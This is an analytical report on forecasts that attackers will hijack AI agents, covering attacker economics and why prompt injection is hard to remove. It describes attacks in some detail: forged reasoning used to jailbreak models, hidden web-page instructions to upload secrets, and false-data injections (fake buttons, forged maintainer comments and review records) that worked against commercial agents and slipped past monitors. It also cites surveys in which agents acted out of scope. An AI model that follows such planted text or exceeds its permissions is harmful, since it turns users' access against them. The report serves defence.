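Both trends concern attackers' use of AI. Google's *Outpace automated cyber threats with security built for nonstop defense* (2026), published on 16 November, also emphasizes autonomous attacks. A year earlier, Google had listed prompt injection as one of its three main AI threats. But it has not dropped the subject. Mandiant's *AI risk and resilience* (2026), published in September, warns that one poisoned data source, software component or extension can turn a trusted agent into a route for exploring and moving through a company's network.

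TrendAI, the enterprise security business of Trend Micro, made the most specific forecast about agents' access, predicting that by the end of 2027 criminal markets will price compromised systems by the AI access they offer, as they already do for cryptocurrency wallets and cloud accounts. According to IT-Online, TrendAI expects thieves to collect keys for language models, login cookies for AI services, access tokens, agents' configuration files and MCP credentials. Thieves already steal ordinary logins with malware and phishing kits, and TrendAI expects them to treat AI access as a separate and more valuable category.

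TrendAI based this partly on what it had found in 2026. Its researchers counted more than 23,000 copies of LiteLLM, a gateway program that connects a company's applications to language models, that anyone could reach over the internet. More than 3,000 had MCP switched on. Voice&Data's *AI infrastructure opens new gateways to cloud compromise* explains that some companies run their agents' tools on the gateway under the gateway's own cloud identity. An attacker who exploits a flaw in the gateway can then obtain keys and service accounts for several cloud systems at once. TrendAI had also observed thefts of configuration files from coding assistants and recorded malicious "skills", add-ons that give an agent new abilities.

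These findings show that the access is exposed and that some thieves want it, but a price on a criminal market would be stronger evidence of demand. TrendAI also predicts that criminals will use stolen cloud credentials to make money from the victims' AI services more often than from cryptocurrency mining, which has been the most common use until now. That would be a rise in LLMjacking rather than agent hijacking.

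Bob McArdle, TrendAI's director of cybercrime research, expects extortion groups to threaten to tamper with the AI systems that manage a company's data, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Set to Revolutionize Ransomware Following “Stagnant” Few Years*, which covered his remarks at a conference in Dublin on 11 November. Companies are centralising their data so that AI can process it, which gives extortionists a single target. After an attack, a company could no longer trust what its AI systems produced, even if its computers still worked. By TrendAI's own count, four of its twelve forecasts for 2026 came true, six partly came true and two failed, according to Heute's *Falsches Update könnte riesigen IT-Ausfall auslösen*.

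Derek Manky, who leads the global threat intelligence team at the security company Fortinet, set out the company's view on 3 December in *AI, trusted access, criminal services are changing the outlook for defenders*. Manky (2026) argues that an agent "can become a valuable target even without a conventional software vulnerability", because an attacker who hijacks it can use its legitimate permissions. The damage depends on what the agent can reach and do, and whether it stays on its assigned task. Manky gives no figure for how often agents will be hijacked.

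Manky also expects criminals to adopt AI services only where they produce useful results at an attractive cost, and notes that advertised criminal tools don't always work reliably. Manky writes that progress on separate tasks does not yet show that a fully autonomous attack can work reliably in an unfamiliar environment. Ledzian is more confident on this point. Fortinet had earlier predicted that swarms of attacking agents would begin to coordinate tasks "semi-autonomously" by 2027, SecurityBrief Asia reported.

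Kaspersky's forecast, which Gibson summarised on 4 December, includes the sentence "Attacks conducted via AI agents will become commonplace." The explanation that follows is about the attacker's own agents, although "via" alone could also mean that attackers go through a victim's agent. Kaspersky expects AI to coordinate the steps of an attack, so attackers will need less skill, and the human will set objectives and supervise the model instead of carrying out each task. Kaspersky's prediction therefore does not support Gerry's, although a headline about "attacks involving AI agents" would fit both.

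Vladislav Tushkanov, who heads Kaspersky's AI research centre, cautioned that exact predictions even a year ahead have become "nearly impossible" because developments that once took years now happen in weeks.

### How much each forecast claims

Experts have made four different predictions about agents as targets. The table lists them from the weakest claim to the strongest, with the evidence that would settle each one.

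| Claim | Who makes it | What would confirm it | What would count against it | Who has the figures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attackers will target agents | Gartner (Plummer), Manky | One well-documented hijacking | Years of wide use without one | Anyone who investigates and publishes a case |
| Such attacks will grow | Google, in Greenberg | More attacks than the year before, under the same definition | A flat or falling count with equally good reporting | Security firms, for what they see; Greenberg names no common count |
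| They will cause a stated share of breaches | Gartner | A quarter or more of a representative sample of breaches | A share well below a quarter | Gartner names no source; breach investigators would have to record the agent's role |
| They will overtake attacks on people | Palo Alto Networks; Gerry, in Axios | More attacks on agents than on people, counted the same way | People still ahead when the forecast expires | Reports that rank routes of entry, if they list agents separately |

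The most modest prediction, that attackers would target AI agents, has already come true, as the Nx attack of August 2025 showed. Further cases can show how serious such attacks are.

Growth in hijackings is harder to establish, because the number of agents is growing too. If companies run three times as many agents as last year and attackers hijack twice as many, Google's forecast is right, but the average agent is less likely to be hijacked. The count could also rise because detection improves. Hijackings are hard to spot in ordinary logs, so early counts probably miss many cases that investigators with better records would later find.

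Checking a forecast of the share of breaches that go through agents requires a count of all breaches as well as those. Security firms investigate the breaches their customers bring to them, which may not be typical. Investigators also have to decide how to classify mixed cases. The North Korean operation that Google described in November was an attack on people if classified by its first point of entry, but a count of every breach in which an attacker exploited an agent would include it.

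Existing categories can also hide attacks on agents. Axios reports that identity-based attacks made up 60 percent of the cases that Cisco's incident response team handled in 2024. That category could include break-ins that use a stolen agent key as well as those that use an employee's password. Thefts from agents could then rise without changing the published ranking.

Gerry's claim sounds stronger than Gartner's, but either could be true without the other. Suppose investigators sort 100 breaches by first point of entry and find:

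- 24 through agents;
- 22 through phishing;
- 20 through software flaws;
- 18 through stolen passwords;
- 16 through suppliers.

If agents were the most common vector but accounted for slightly less than 25 percent of breaches, Gerry's prediction would be right and Gartner's would be wrong. If 30 percent of breaches came through agents and 40 percent through phishing, the reverse would be true.

The first set of numbers might not confirm Palo Alto Networks' forecast either. If attackers got half of the stolen passwords by tricking employees, 31 breaches would have begun with a person and 24 with an agent. "Primary target" could also refer to attempts, which far outnumber breaches. Criminals can send millions of phishing emails at little cost, so people might remain the most frequent target even in a year when attacks on agents caused larger losses. Palo Alto Networks did not say which measure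 it meant, though it did give its forecast an end date, the close of 2026.

TrendAI's prediction about criminal markets concerns the value of access, not the number of attacks, so it doesn't fit on this scale. Researchers who monitor those markets can check it fairly easily by looking at whether sellers advertise AI access and charge more for it. If listings at the end of 2027 still don't mention AI access, the prediction will have failed.

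### Commercial interests and dissenting views

Most of these forecasters sell something that companies are more likely to buy if they believe the forecast. Palo Alto Networks, which sells "AI firewall" tools, also predicts that companies will adopt such tools widely in 2026. Google's November post on autonomous attacks promotes a Google defence product. Gartner sells advice on the risks it predicts. But these firms also investigate or study many real intrusions, so they may see a change before others do. Their financial interest is a good reason to ask for definitions and data, especially where a forecast has a precise number and no published method.

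Sophos also has security products to sell, but Alex Rose, its head of global affairs and policy, told IT Brew that the industry is unlikely to face any monumentally new challenges in 2027. Rose expects existing threats to take some new forms, and thinks defenders already have the tools to detect and respond to them if they monitor their alerts and act quickly. In its 2026 report on AI security, Sophos likewise found that AI was shortening attacks but not producing new types. One group used agents to quickly refine ways around security software, work that would have taken a human developer weeks.

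The same Sophos report nevertheless describes thieves harvesting the credentials around companies' AI services. Sophos and TrendAI agree that AI access attracts criminals. But Rose still sees good identity management as the answer, arguing that attackers mostly want easy access and money. Michael Viton, a security director at the automation company UiPath, gave IT Brew similar advice, which was to replace long-lived credentials with short-lived ones. Viton was more concerned about the year ahead, because he expects more specialised agents to make defence harder.

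Forrester again expects more damage from companies' own decisions. Professional Security's *AI, cyber predictions* lists Forrester's five predictions for 2027, and none is about attackers hijacking agents. Forrester predicts that a flaw in AI-generated software will cause a global outage, and that a company will suffer a data breach after switching models to save money. The other three concern a lawsuit over AI that forces out an organisation's leaders, spending of over a billion dollars on AI usage, and natural disasters.

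S&P Global, which sells credit ratings and financial data, has less to gain from demand for security products. Asianet Newsable's *AI Reasoning Models Expected to Significantly Escalate Cyber Threats* reported S&P's forecast for 2027 on 5 December. The forecast is mainly about attackers using AI to find and exploit flaws faster than companies can repair them. S&P noted that Microsoft found 1,411 vulnerabilities in its products in October 2026 alone, compared with 1,130 in all of 2025. It also warned that many companies depend on the same few cloud providers and AI components, so one flaw could cause failures across several industries at once. Such flaws put the systems that agents run on at risk, but S&P's argument doesn't depend on anyone deceiving an agent.

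Government agencies and independent researchers have mostly described the danger without predicting its size. Companies can use the guidance from the Australian Cyber Security Centre and its partners, or Willison's lethal trifecta, to identify what to fix, but neither includes a date or a rate to compare with Gartner's 25 percent.

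## Why attackers might move from people to agents

Most forecasters who expect attackers to turn to agents give an economic reason. Agents hold valuable access and work around the clock, and companies keep adding more of them, so deceiving agents should pay. A short formula shows what has to be true for that to happen. For an attacker who wants money:

Expected profit = N × p × q × v − C

- N is the number of agents that meet the bait, such as a web page with planted instructions.
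- p is the chance that the model obeys.
- q is the chance that the agent's permissions and controls then let the act through.
- v is the value the attacker takes each time.
- C is the cost of the campaign.

N is smaller than the number of agents in use, because an agent that never opens the page earns the attacker nothing. Besides writing the bait, C covers finding victims and turning access into money. Herley (2016) includes both of these costs in *Security, Cyber-crime and Scale* and considers cost the main constraint on financially motivated attackers. Spies and saboteurs may accept a loss to reach a particular target, so the formula hardly applies to them.

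More agents raise N, and wider permissions raise both q and v. Greater competence can help or hinder attackers. Companies trust a capable agent with more valuable work, and if hijacked, it can finish a long theft that a weaker agent would fail to complete. But a capable model may also recognise tricks more often, as the AI code reviewer did when hackerbot-claw rewrote its instructions.

Multiplying the average p by the average q can give the wrong result. Suppose half of all agents have no controls and run a model that obeys 30 percent of the time. The other half run a model that never obeys, behind controls that block everything. The average p is 15 percent and the average q is 50 percent, which multiply to 7.5 percent. But the attack works on 15 percent of agents, because the agents whose models sometimes obey are the same ones that lack controls. The error can also go the other way if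 companies put their tightest controls on the agents with the most valuable access.

### How many agents there are and what they can reach

Gartner (2026) forecast in April that the average Fortune Global 500 company would have more than 150,000 agents by 2028, up from fewer than 15 in 2025.

Counts of agents per organisation from late 2026 are still small. *AI agents inherit employee access, and nobody's watching how they use it* (Help Net Security, 2026) reports data that Nudge Security collected from its customers' systems. Among organisations with at least one agent, the median had seven, and about 44 percent had more than ten. These customers may be much smaller than the companies in Gartner's forecast, and the two firms may define agents differently.

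Most organisations use AI agents. In a January 2026 Cloud Security Alliance survey of 228 IT and security professionals, only 15 percent said their organisations used no agents in production, and two thirds said theirs had agents that automate tasks, according to Help Net Security's *Who owns AI agent access?* (2026).

Many of these agents use a person's access. Nudge Security found that an agent often uses a key belonging to the employee who built it, or a permission the employee once gave by clicking "allow". An agent that a sales manager builds in a customer database can therefore reach whatever the manager can. In the Cloud Security Alliance survey, 31 percent of organisations let agents operate under a human user's identity and 43 percent used shared or generic accounts, with some doing both.

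The surveys also suggest that controls often let an agent's actions through. *AI agent permissions are outrunning security* (Zorz, 2026) reports that 70 percent of organisations let agents act without human sign-off, while only 49 percent can audit every action. A survey by Delinea, which sells identity security, found that 42 percent of IT and security leaders had no automatic way to remove an AI tool's access when its session ended. Fewer than one in five had caught their most recent case of an agent exceeding its scope while it was happening, according to *AI agents keep access to company data after their work is done* (Help Net Security, 2026). In another survey, 65 percent of enterprises had seen agents act out of scope (Mascellino, 2026, *65% of Enterprises Have Seen AI Agents Act Out of Scope*).

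None of these percentages is q, because a company that lets an agent sort support tickets without sign-off may still require approval for every payment. An attacker would need to know how many agents can carry out a particular act without approval, and none of these surveys measures that.

### Stealing $3 at a time

Zscaler's *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents* describes a fraudulent site that asked for $3 for a fake software licence, and 4 of 26 models paid when Zscaler tested them in an agent with no spending limit. If p is 4/26 and the agent can pay freely, so that q is 1, each agent that meets the bait yields on average:

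4/26 × 1 × $3 = about $0.46

At an assumed cost of $500, a campaign then needs 1,084 such agents to break even. With Nudge Security's median of seven agents per organisation, every agent at about 155 organisations would have to visit the same page and be able to pay.

The result depends heavily on p and q. In the table, q is the share of agents that can pay without approval.

| p | q | Average yield per agent | Agents needed to recover $500 |
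|---|---|---|---|
| 4 in 26 | All | $0.46 | 1,084 |
| 4 in 26 | 1 in 10 | $0.046 | 10,834 |
| 1 in 100 | All | $0.03 | 16,667 |
| 1 in 100 | 1 in 10 | $0.003 | 166,667 |

The fraction 4/26 is a share of tested models, which may differ from the share of deployed agents. None of the four models that paid came from OpenAI or Anthropic, and Help Net Security reports that Nudge Security found OpenAI's products in 97 percent of organisations and Anthropic's in 95 percent. The real p for office agents could therefore be well below 4/26. It could be higher for another group, for example if one of the four models ran a popular shopping agent.

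The $500 may be too high. *Fake News, Real Crashes* (2026), a study of attacks on AI trading agents, puts the cost of having a language model write a false news item at under one cent. With total costs of $50, the $3 campaign would break even at 109 agents. The page Zscaler found was aimed at people as well as agents, and a scammer who already runs a page aimed at people can add hidden text for agents at almost no extra cost. Still, even 10,000 agents able to pay would bring in only about $4,600.

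### Stealing a customer database

Now suppose the attacker picks one company whose agent can read its customer records, and could get $50,000 for the data by selling it or by extorting the company. N is 1. Let p stay at 4/26, and let q be 0.2 because controls on outgoing data stop four attempts in five. Apart from p, all these figures are invented for illustration. The expected takings are:

1 × 4/26 × 0.2 × $50,000 = about $1,538

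After costs of $500, the attacker makes about $1,038 on average, and would break even if the data were worth $16,250. But attacking one company usually requires some research into it. If that research raised the cost to $2,000, the attacker would lose about $462 on average.

About 97 of every 100 such attempts would earn nothing, so the attacker needs many companies to target or enough money to absorb a long run of failures. Trying the same company again helps only if the first failure was due to chance. If the company uses one of the 22 models that refused to pay in Zscaler's test, the same text may fail every time.

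Attackers also have difficulty choosing which company to target. Herley's *The Plight of the Targeted Attacker in a World of Scale* compares attacks that take little extra effort as the number of victims grows, such as mass phishing, with attacks that take effort for each victim. The targeted attacker reaches far fewer people and can compete only if a few victims are worth much more than the rest and the attacker can tell who they are. Agents meet the first condition because some have much more valuable access than others, but an outsider can rarely see which agent can open which database.

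In *Security, Cyber-crime and Scale*, Herley calculates that if one target in 10,000 is profitable and the attacker needs one success in 20 attempts, the attacker must find a visible sign that is 500 times more common among profitable targets than among the others.

Herley counts well-researched phishing as an attack that doesn't scale, because someone has to study each victim. A hijacked agent could do some of that work itself, since it can already open its owner's files and messages. One general instruction to look for anything valuable can therefore produce a theft tailored to each company, with the owner paying for the computing. The Nx malware used this approach in 2025, although many of the assistants it started returned harmless files.

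The thief still has to turn the access into money. Banks can reverse most transfers, so criminals who steal bank passwords need "money mules", people who receive the stolen money and send it on in a form that the bank can't recall. According to Herley, the shortage of mules limits this kind of theft more than the supply of passwords does. In a similar example from *Fake News, Real Crashes*, one false news item could make each trading agent that read it place about $16,000 of orders. An attacker who traded ahead of those orders would make only about $10 per agent (v in the formula), and would need capital and access to a broker.

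### Why many workable attacks stay rare

Security specialists often reason that a system is only as strong as its weakest part and that attackers will find that part. *Where Do All the Attacks Go?* (Florêncio and Herley, 2011) pointed out that if this were so, people would suffer far more harm than they do. Huge numbers of people chose weak passwords and reused them, yet estimates put the share of users who had an account hijacked in a year below 5 percent.

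Their explanation starts with an attacker who targets a whole population and can't tell in advance who is vulnerable. They multiply each user's chance of succumbing by the attacker's gain if that happens, then add up the results. They multiply the total by the chance that a bank or other service provider fails to stop the fraud, and subtract the cost of reaching everyone. This is nearly the same as N × p × q × v − C, with the provider's fraud checks included in q. An attack that would work very well on a few people loses money if the attacker also has to pay for all the failed attempts.

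Florêncio and Herley give the example of people who use their dog's name as their bank password. Suppose 1 percent of customers do this, 1 percent have a dog whose name a program could find online, and 1 percent have a bank username it could find. If these are independent, an attacker gets into one account per million customers. If 100 attackers have the same idea, they all get into the same account and have to share what is in it.

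The same reasoning applies to agents. A researcher can show that a planted email makes an assistant hand over its owner's files, but the attack may still lose money across all the assistants that receive it. Competition can also reduce profits. If one sentence reliably fools a popular model, every criminal who learns it can rob the same companies, and a stolen customer database is worth less when ten thieves are selling it.

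But one part of the explanation applies less to agents than to people. Florêncio and Herley concluded that users can all be careless as long as they are careless in different ways, since each weakness is then too rare to be worth exploiting. Someone who uses their dog's name as a password is safe mainly because few others do. Agents that run on the same model are likely to share its weaknesses.

### When attackers would switch

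Attackers have limited time, so even a profitable attack on agents will draw them away from people only if it earns more per hour of work than their best alternative, whether that is phishing, stolen passwords or unpatched software. Suppose the $3 campaign reaches 5,000 agents able to pay and takes 40 hours of work. It would make about $1,808, or $45 an hour. If the same criminal could make $3,000 from 40 hours of phishing, or $75 an hour, phishing would remain the better choice.

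Florêncio and Herley give a real example of an attack that criminals had little reason to use. Researchers had found a way to make European payment terminals accept a card without its PIN, but the terminals also accepted American cards, which had no such protection. Florêncio and Herley also note that attackers have different costs, so several methods can coexist. Someone who already runs fake software sites might find it worthwhile to attack agents long before a phishing gang does.

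O'Donnell (2008), in *When Malware Attacks (Anything but Windows)*, used game theory to predict when attackers would make a similar switch, from Windows computers to Macs. As Andy Greenberg's *Cybercrime Game Theory* (2012), an article in Forbes, explains the model, O'Donnell assumed that every Windows user ran antivirus software that caught 80 percent of new malware and that no Mac user ran any. All computers were equally valuable to an attacker. If f is the share of computers that are not Macs and v is the value of infecting one, the two targets are equally attractive when:

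(1 − 0.8) × f × v = (1 − f) × v

v cancels and f is 5/6, so Macs become the better target once they exceed one sixth of all computers, or about 16.7 percent. Macs could be attractive while still a small minority because Windows users' defences made each attack on Windows less likely to succeed.

In April 2012, malware called Flashback infected around 700,000 Macs. Rik Farrow notes in *Musings* (;login:, 2012) that Macs then had only about 11 percent of the market. O'Donnell told Andy Greenberg that antivirus software had become more effective than the model assumed. In a test that March, the weakest product caught about 93 percent of malware. Greenberg used that figure to calculate that attackers would start targeting Macs at a market share of 6.5 percent. The best product caught 99.7 percent, which would lower the threshold to 0.3 percent.

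Neither version predicted the date correctly. O'Donnell's original threshold would have put the switch after Flashback, and Macs had passed the revised threshold years before it. O'Donnell acknowledged that the model left out the effort of learning to attack a new system. That effort was considerable. Scientific American's *Big Mac Attack* reports that criminals could buy ready-made Windows malware but had to build their own tools to attack Macs, because there was no real market for Mac malware. Flashback also had a more specific cause, a Java flaw that Apple left unpatched for 48 days after a fix existed for other systems.

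O'Donnell's model suggests that the better companies protect their employees, the more attractive their agents become to attackers, even if agents are few. Suppose a campaign reaches nine people for every agent, each is worth the same to the attacker, and one person in 100 is fooled. Agents become the better target if more than nine in 100 obey the attacker. If an agent is worth nine times as much as a person, the threshold falls to one in 100. The Mac case is a reason not to predict the year in which attackers will switch. TrendAI forecasts that criminals will buy and sell access to AI systems, and a ready market would remove much of the cost of switching.

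### One text, many copies

A phishing email has to persuade people with different habits and suspicions, but an attacker can test a planted instruction on a model and then use it against thousands of agents that run that model. *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (2025) warns that a single hostile prompt can make agents built on the same model fail at the same time. Smaller models trained to imitate a large one may also inherit its exploitable defects, according to *Exposing Vulnerability Monoculture Through Systemic Adversarial Robustness* (2026).

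Companies rely on the same few suppliers. At least 91 percent of the organisations in Nudge Security's data have both OpenAI and Anthropic products, but their agents ran on 15 platforms, each with its own tools and permission settings. The same model can also respond differently to the same page. In another of Zscaler's tests, some models mistook a fake cryptocurrency site for the real one, but none did when the tester also supplied the official site. Sharing a model therefore makes p more similar across companies, but q can still differ widely.

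Agents also work at night and at weekends. An agent that checks for new mail every few minutes will read the bait soon after it arrives, and its owner may not see the result until Monday. This raises N and gives the thief time to use what the agent sends, but it doesn't make the model more likely to follow the bait's instructions.

Shared models help defenders too. A company that hosts a model can retrain it or add a filter, and every agent using the service gets the change without its owner doing anything, whereas no one can update a million employees that way. Apple did something partly similar in response to Flashback, when it released an update that closed the Java flaw and removed the malware from infected Macs. N then includes only the agents that encounter the bait before the fix. A campaign that needs 1,084 agents to break even could fail if the provider notices it after 500.

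An attack that reaches millions also alerts defenders and attracts rival criminals, as Herley points out. An attacker who targets fewer agents is harder to notice but loses much of the advantage of scale. Popular providers also have a commercial reason to respond. *Malware and Market Share* (Arce, 2016) models competition between computing platforms when attackers prefer the larger one, and finds that the leader must keep investing more in security to hold its position. But a provider's fix doesn't reach copies of a model that companies have downloaded and run themselves, or smaller models that have already inherited the flaw.

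### Older methods still pay

AI is also making it cheaper to attack people and software. The blogger lucavauda argues in *Failure got cheap* that when the cost of an attack falls a thousandfold, attackers can stop choosing targets carefully and make more attempts instead. An attacker with a capable model can write a tailored email to each employee or look for unpatched servers at little expense. These attacks are therefore more profitable than they were a few years ago, which gives attackers less reason to move to agents.

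Criminals also know what to expect from the older methods. A thief who tries a stolen password finds out at once whether it works. With a planted instruction, the attacker may never learn whether any agent read it, whether the model refused or whether a control blocked the action, which makes it hard to improve the next attempt.

In *Predicting The First Wave of Attacks Against Agentic Systems*, Jason Rebholz of Evoke Security, which sells protection for agents, expects attackers to begin with the methods they already use. Rebholz's example is the hackers who broke into the casino company MGM. They phoned its help desk, posed as an employee, got the employee's login reset, and used it to move through the company's systems. If the employee had had AI agents, the hackers could have used those too.

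For a thief with the employee's login, p is close to 1, because the request appears to come from the agent's owner and the agent has no reason to refuse. The thief gets the agent's access and its help in searching through the data, without hiding any instructions. Each new agent an employee sets up can therefore make the employee's password more valuable, which gives attackers another reason to keep deceiving people.

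## Why the weakness is hard to remove

The forecasts assume that planted text will keep deceiving agents. If developers could fix prompt injection like an ordinary bug, p in the profit formula would fall to zero for this kind of attack, and attackers would need other routes, such as stolen logins. A complete fix is unlikely because of how language models process text.

### One stream of text

A model reads text as a single sequence of tokens, which are words or parts of words, and predicts the next one. Developers tag each part of the sequence with its role and train models to treat text from a tool as information, not as orders.

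The tags are part of the sequence too. An operating system can stop a program from opening a file, whatever the program does, but nothing outside the model checks that the model follows instructions only from the user. The model follows the tags because it was trained to, and trained behaviour can fail on text unlike the training examples. Chu surveyed 116 papers on agent security and traced every attack on agents' use of tools in that survey to misplaced trust in who is speaking.

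### The comparison with SQL injection

Programs use a language called SQL to query databases. Suppose a website looks up customers by name and pastes whatever a visitor types into an SQL command. A visitor who types a fragment of SQL instead of a name can change the command, and the database may then return every customer's record.

Developers prevent this with a parameterised query. The program sends the database a command with a placeholder for the name, and supplies the name separately. The placeholder can hold only a value, so the database looks up whatever the visitor typed as a name, even if it is valid SQL.

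*Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, published in December 2025 by David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), argues that language models have no equivalent of the separation databases can make between instructions and data. A developer can mark off a web page with tags, but the model still predicts the next token from everything in its context, including the page. A database can look up a name without interpreting it, but a model has to interpret an email's sentences to summarise them, so any instruction among them could affect the output.

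David C therefore calls a language model an "inherently confusable deputy" and tells organisations to treat prompt injection as a risk that will remain after they have done what they can. If a system can't tolerate that risk, it may be a poor use for a language model. David C also warns against any product whose seller claims it can "stop" prompt injection.

This argument rules out a guarantee like the one a parameterised query gives. But a model could learn to tell instructions from data almost perfectly without an enforced boundary, so only experiments can show how often models fail.

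### How models infer who is speaking

Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026) propose in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* that models judge the source of a text by how it sounds and largely ignore its tag. On this hypothesis, a command on a web page works because it reads like something a user would write. They distinguish between a model resisting such a command because it perceives that the text came from a tool, which would protect it against any wording, and resisting because it recognises a familiar attack, which would leave it exposed to new ones.

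Their first experiments used forged reasoning. Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and this text has its own role, which the model trusts. The researchers had another model write reasoning that imitated the target's style and concluded that a forbidden request was acceptable. They then put the forgery in a user's message or a web page, so its tag marked it as text the target had not written.

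Forged reasoning was tested on six OpenAI models with 313 harmful requests. Plain requests and standard tricks worked at most 4 percent of the time. With forged reasoning, success rose above 80 percent on three models and to between 17 and 52 percent on the three in the GPT-5 family. In another test, an agent was asked to summarise a web page containing a hidden instruction to upload a file of secrets. The instruction alone worked 26 percent of the time on one model and at most 2 percent on the others. With forged reasoning added, it worked 56 to 70 percent of the time, depending on the model.

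The quality of the forged argument made little difference. Absurd justifications, such as that the user was wearing a green shirt, worked 60 percent of the time, and plausible ones worked 63 percent of the time. Style mattered far more. Rewording the forgeries to keep the argument but remove the model's characteristic phrasing cut the success rate from 61 to 10 percent.

To see what happens inside a model, Ye and colleagues built what they call role probes. They wrapped identical passages of ordinary web text in five different role tags and recorded the model's internal activity. They then trained a simple classifier to work out the tag from that activity. Because the passages were the same, the classifier could learn only the effect of the tags. For each token t, with internal state h, it gives a probability for every role:

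Reasoning score of t = P(reasoning | h)

The researchers applied the probe to a short conversation about gardening. The model's reasoning scored 85 percent on average with the correct tags and 83 percent with no tags. When they tagged the whole conversation as user text, the same passages still scored 85 percent. In a wider test on four models and 200 conversations, they put users' messages inside tool tags. The average user score stayed between 76 and 88 percent, and the tool score never exceeded 20 percent.

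The scores also predicted which attacks would succeed, before the model had produced any tokens. In 1,000 attempts to hijack an agent, the researchers used the same instruction to upload a file and varied the text around it. Some versions stated that the instruction came from the user. Attacks succeeded 2 percent of the time in the group with the lowest user scores and 70 percent of the time in the group with the highest.

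These results support the hypothesis well for the models tested. However, the probes covered only four models, with 20 to 120 billion parameters, and larger models may separate roles better. Training has also weakened the forged-reasoning attack. OpenAI's *GPT‑Red* (2026) describes an automated attacker that the company uses to train its models. "Fake Chain-of-Thought" attacks succeeded over 95 percent of the time on GPT-5.1 but under 10 percent on GPT-5.6 Sol, released in 2026.

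The newer model may have improved because it perceives roles better, or only because it has learned to recognise forged reasoning. Ye and colleagues argue that the second defence has drawbacks, because a model that can't tell whose reasoning it is reading must also distrust its own, and one that distrusts uploads may refuse an upload its user wants. OpenAI found no loss of general ability in GPT-5.6 and no rise in needless refusals, so these drawbacks may be smaller than Ye and colleagues expect. Role probes on the newer models could show whether training changed how they perceive roles.

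### False data without an instruction

Separating instructions from data would not stop every attack. *Agent Data Injection Attacks are Realistic Threats to AI Agents* (Choi, Kim and colleagues, 2026) describes attacks that contain no instructions to the agent. They exploit the mix of trusted and untrusted data in a tool's output. For example, an email service verifies the sender's address, but the sender writes the body. If the body imitates the format of the service's records, a model may read one email as two, the second of which appears to come from a trusted colleague.

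Models often accept false records that an ordinary program would reject for having the wrong punctuation. Across six models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, false records in a common data format succeeded in 31 to 43 percent of cases, and false buttons on web pages succeeded in 33 to 100 percent.

Choi and colleagues made three such attacks work against real products:

- A product review imitates a "Read more" button but carries the internal number of the "Buy now" button. An agent summarising reviews clicks it and buys the product. This worked on Claude in Chrome, Google's Antigravity and Nanobrowser.
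- A comment on a bug report appears to contain a second comment, in which the project's maintainer recommends a fix. A coding agent with orders to apply only the maintainer's fix runs the attacker's command.
- The description of a proposed code change imitates the record of a finished review. The agent approves the change without having read the real code.

The last two worked against Claude Code, Codex and Gemini CLI. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have acknowledged the flaws. The attacker needs to know how the agent lays out its data, but can often learn this from open-source tools or by running the agent.

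In all three cases the agent is still doing the job its user gave it, so many defences miss the attack. The researchers tested several defences with an agent running on GPT-5.2 in simulated email, banking and other services. With no defence beyond the model's training, 0.2 percent of 935 existing instruction attacks succeeded, compared with 49.1 percent of 108 false-data attacks. The 0.2 percent figure comes from a fixed list of attacks, so an attacker who adapted to the model might do better.

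A filter that looked for planted instructions in incoming text flagged none of the 108 attacks. A second model, which checked whether the agent's actions matched the user's request, allowed 94 of them. Making the agent plan its steps before it read outside data reduced the attacks' success rate only to 40.7 percent, because the agent could still take in false data while carrying out a sound plan.

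Filters also have trouble catching malicious instructions. David C points out that attackers can rephrase a blocked sentence in endless ways. OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) adds that the most effective attacks now resemble the lies people tell each other, such as an email that refers to a recent meeting and claims the assistant has authorisation. To catch these attacks, a filter has to detect lies, often without the necessary context.

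### Separating planning from reading

Other defences restrict what can happen if the model is fooled. OpenAI compares an agent to a customer service employee who can give refunds. The employee's company expects some customers to lie, so its payment system caps the refunds the employee can give. The Frontier Model Forum's June 2026 brief calls such limits deterministic, because an ordinary program applies the same rule every time. A classifier that estimates whether a text is hostile is probabilistic and will sometimes be wrong.

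The best-known design of this kind is CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues at Google and ETH Zurich introduced in 2025. It splits the work between two models. The planning model reads the user's request and writes a short program listing the steps. The reading model extracts values from untrusted text but can't use tools. A conventional software interpreter runs the steps, labels each value with its origin, and checks each action against written policies before allowing it.

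CaMeL would have stopped the mailbox theft. To summarise the day's mail, the planning model would plan to fetch the messages, have the reading model summarise them and show the result. The white text could distort the summary, but it couldn't add a search for the contract or an outgoing email, because the planning model would never receive that text.

False data is harder to stop. If a user asks the agent to pay an invoice, the plan already includes a payment, so the attacker only has to change the account number. A policy could require the number to come from the company's own list of suppliers, and the interpreter could use its labels to enforce that. But someone has to write a policy for every kind of action, and the labels have to stay attached to the data through each step.

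Choi and colleagues found that attacks using false data still succeeded 25 percent of the time against CaMeL when it did not track where data came from. With normal tracking, the rate was 23.1 percent because the software lost the origin labels when the reading model extracted values, which they reported as a bug. A strict version that also tracks indirect influence stopped every attack but completed far fewer ordinary tasks.

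The table compares it with two lighter defences. Random labels add an unpredictable code to each field name so that an attacker can't forge a valid field. A fake payment added to a list may still count towards the total, though. Progent blocks tool requests that break a set of rules.

| Defence | False-data attacks that succeeded | Ordinary tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| Model training only | 49.1% | 86.5% |
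| Random labels | 28.7% | 83.3% |
| Progent | 22.2% | 81.4% |
| CaMeL, strict version | 0% | 36.5% |

The Frontier Model Forum writes that under CaMeL untrusted data "cannot silently hijack commands", because the system always tracks where each piece came from. The strict version supports this claim, but the bug in the normal version shows that the guarantee depends on the software that carries the source labels.

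Some of CaMeL's designers later helped describe several other architectures for different kinds of work. A fixed plan suits a job with predictable steps better than one where the next step depends on what the agent finds, as with the agent that changed its plan after the expense system rejected a hotel charge.

### Limiting combined permissions

For riskier uses, the Frontier Model Forum suggests barring any agent from having all three parts of the lethal trifecta at once. David C repeats a related rule from an online discussion between Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista: when a model processes someone's text, its privileges should drop to the level of that person's. A stranger who emails a company can't search its mailbox, so an agent that has just read the stranger's email shouldn't be able to either.

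The limit works against false data as well as planted instructions if other software enforces it. But it also means that an assistant that has read a customer's question can't look through past correspondence to answer it. The Forum also considers granting permissions only for the task that needs them and revoking them straight afterwards, but notes that this fits poorly with recurring jobs, such as updating a calendar from the inbox every day.

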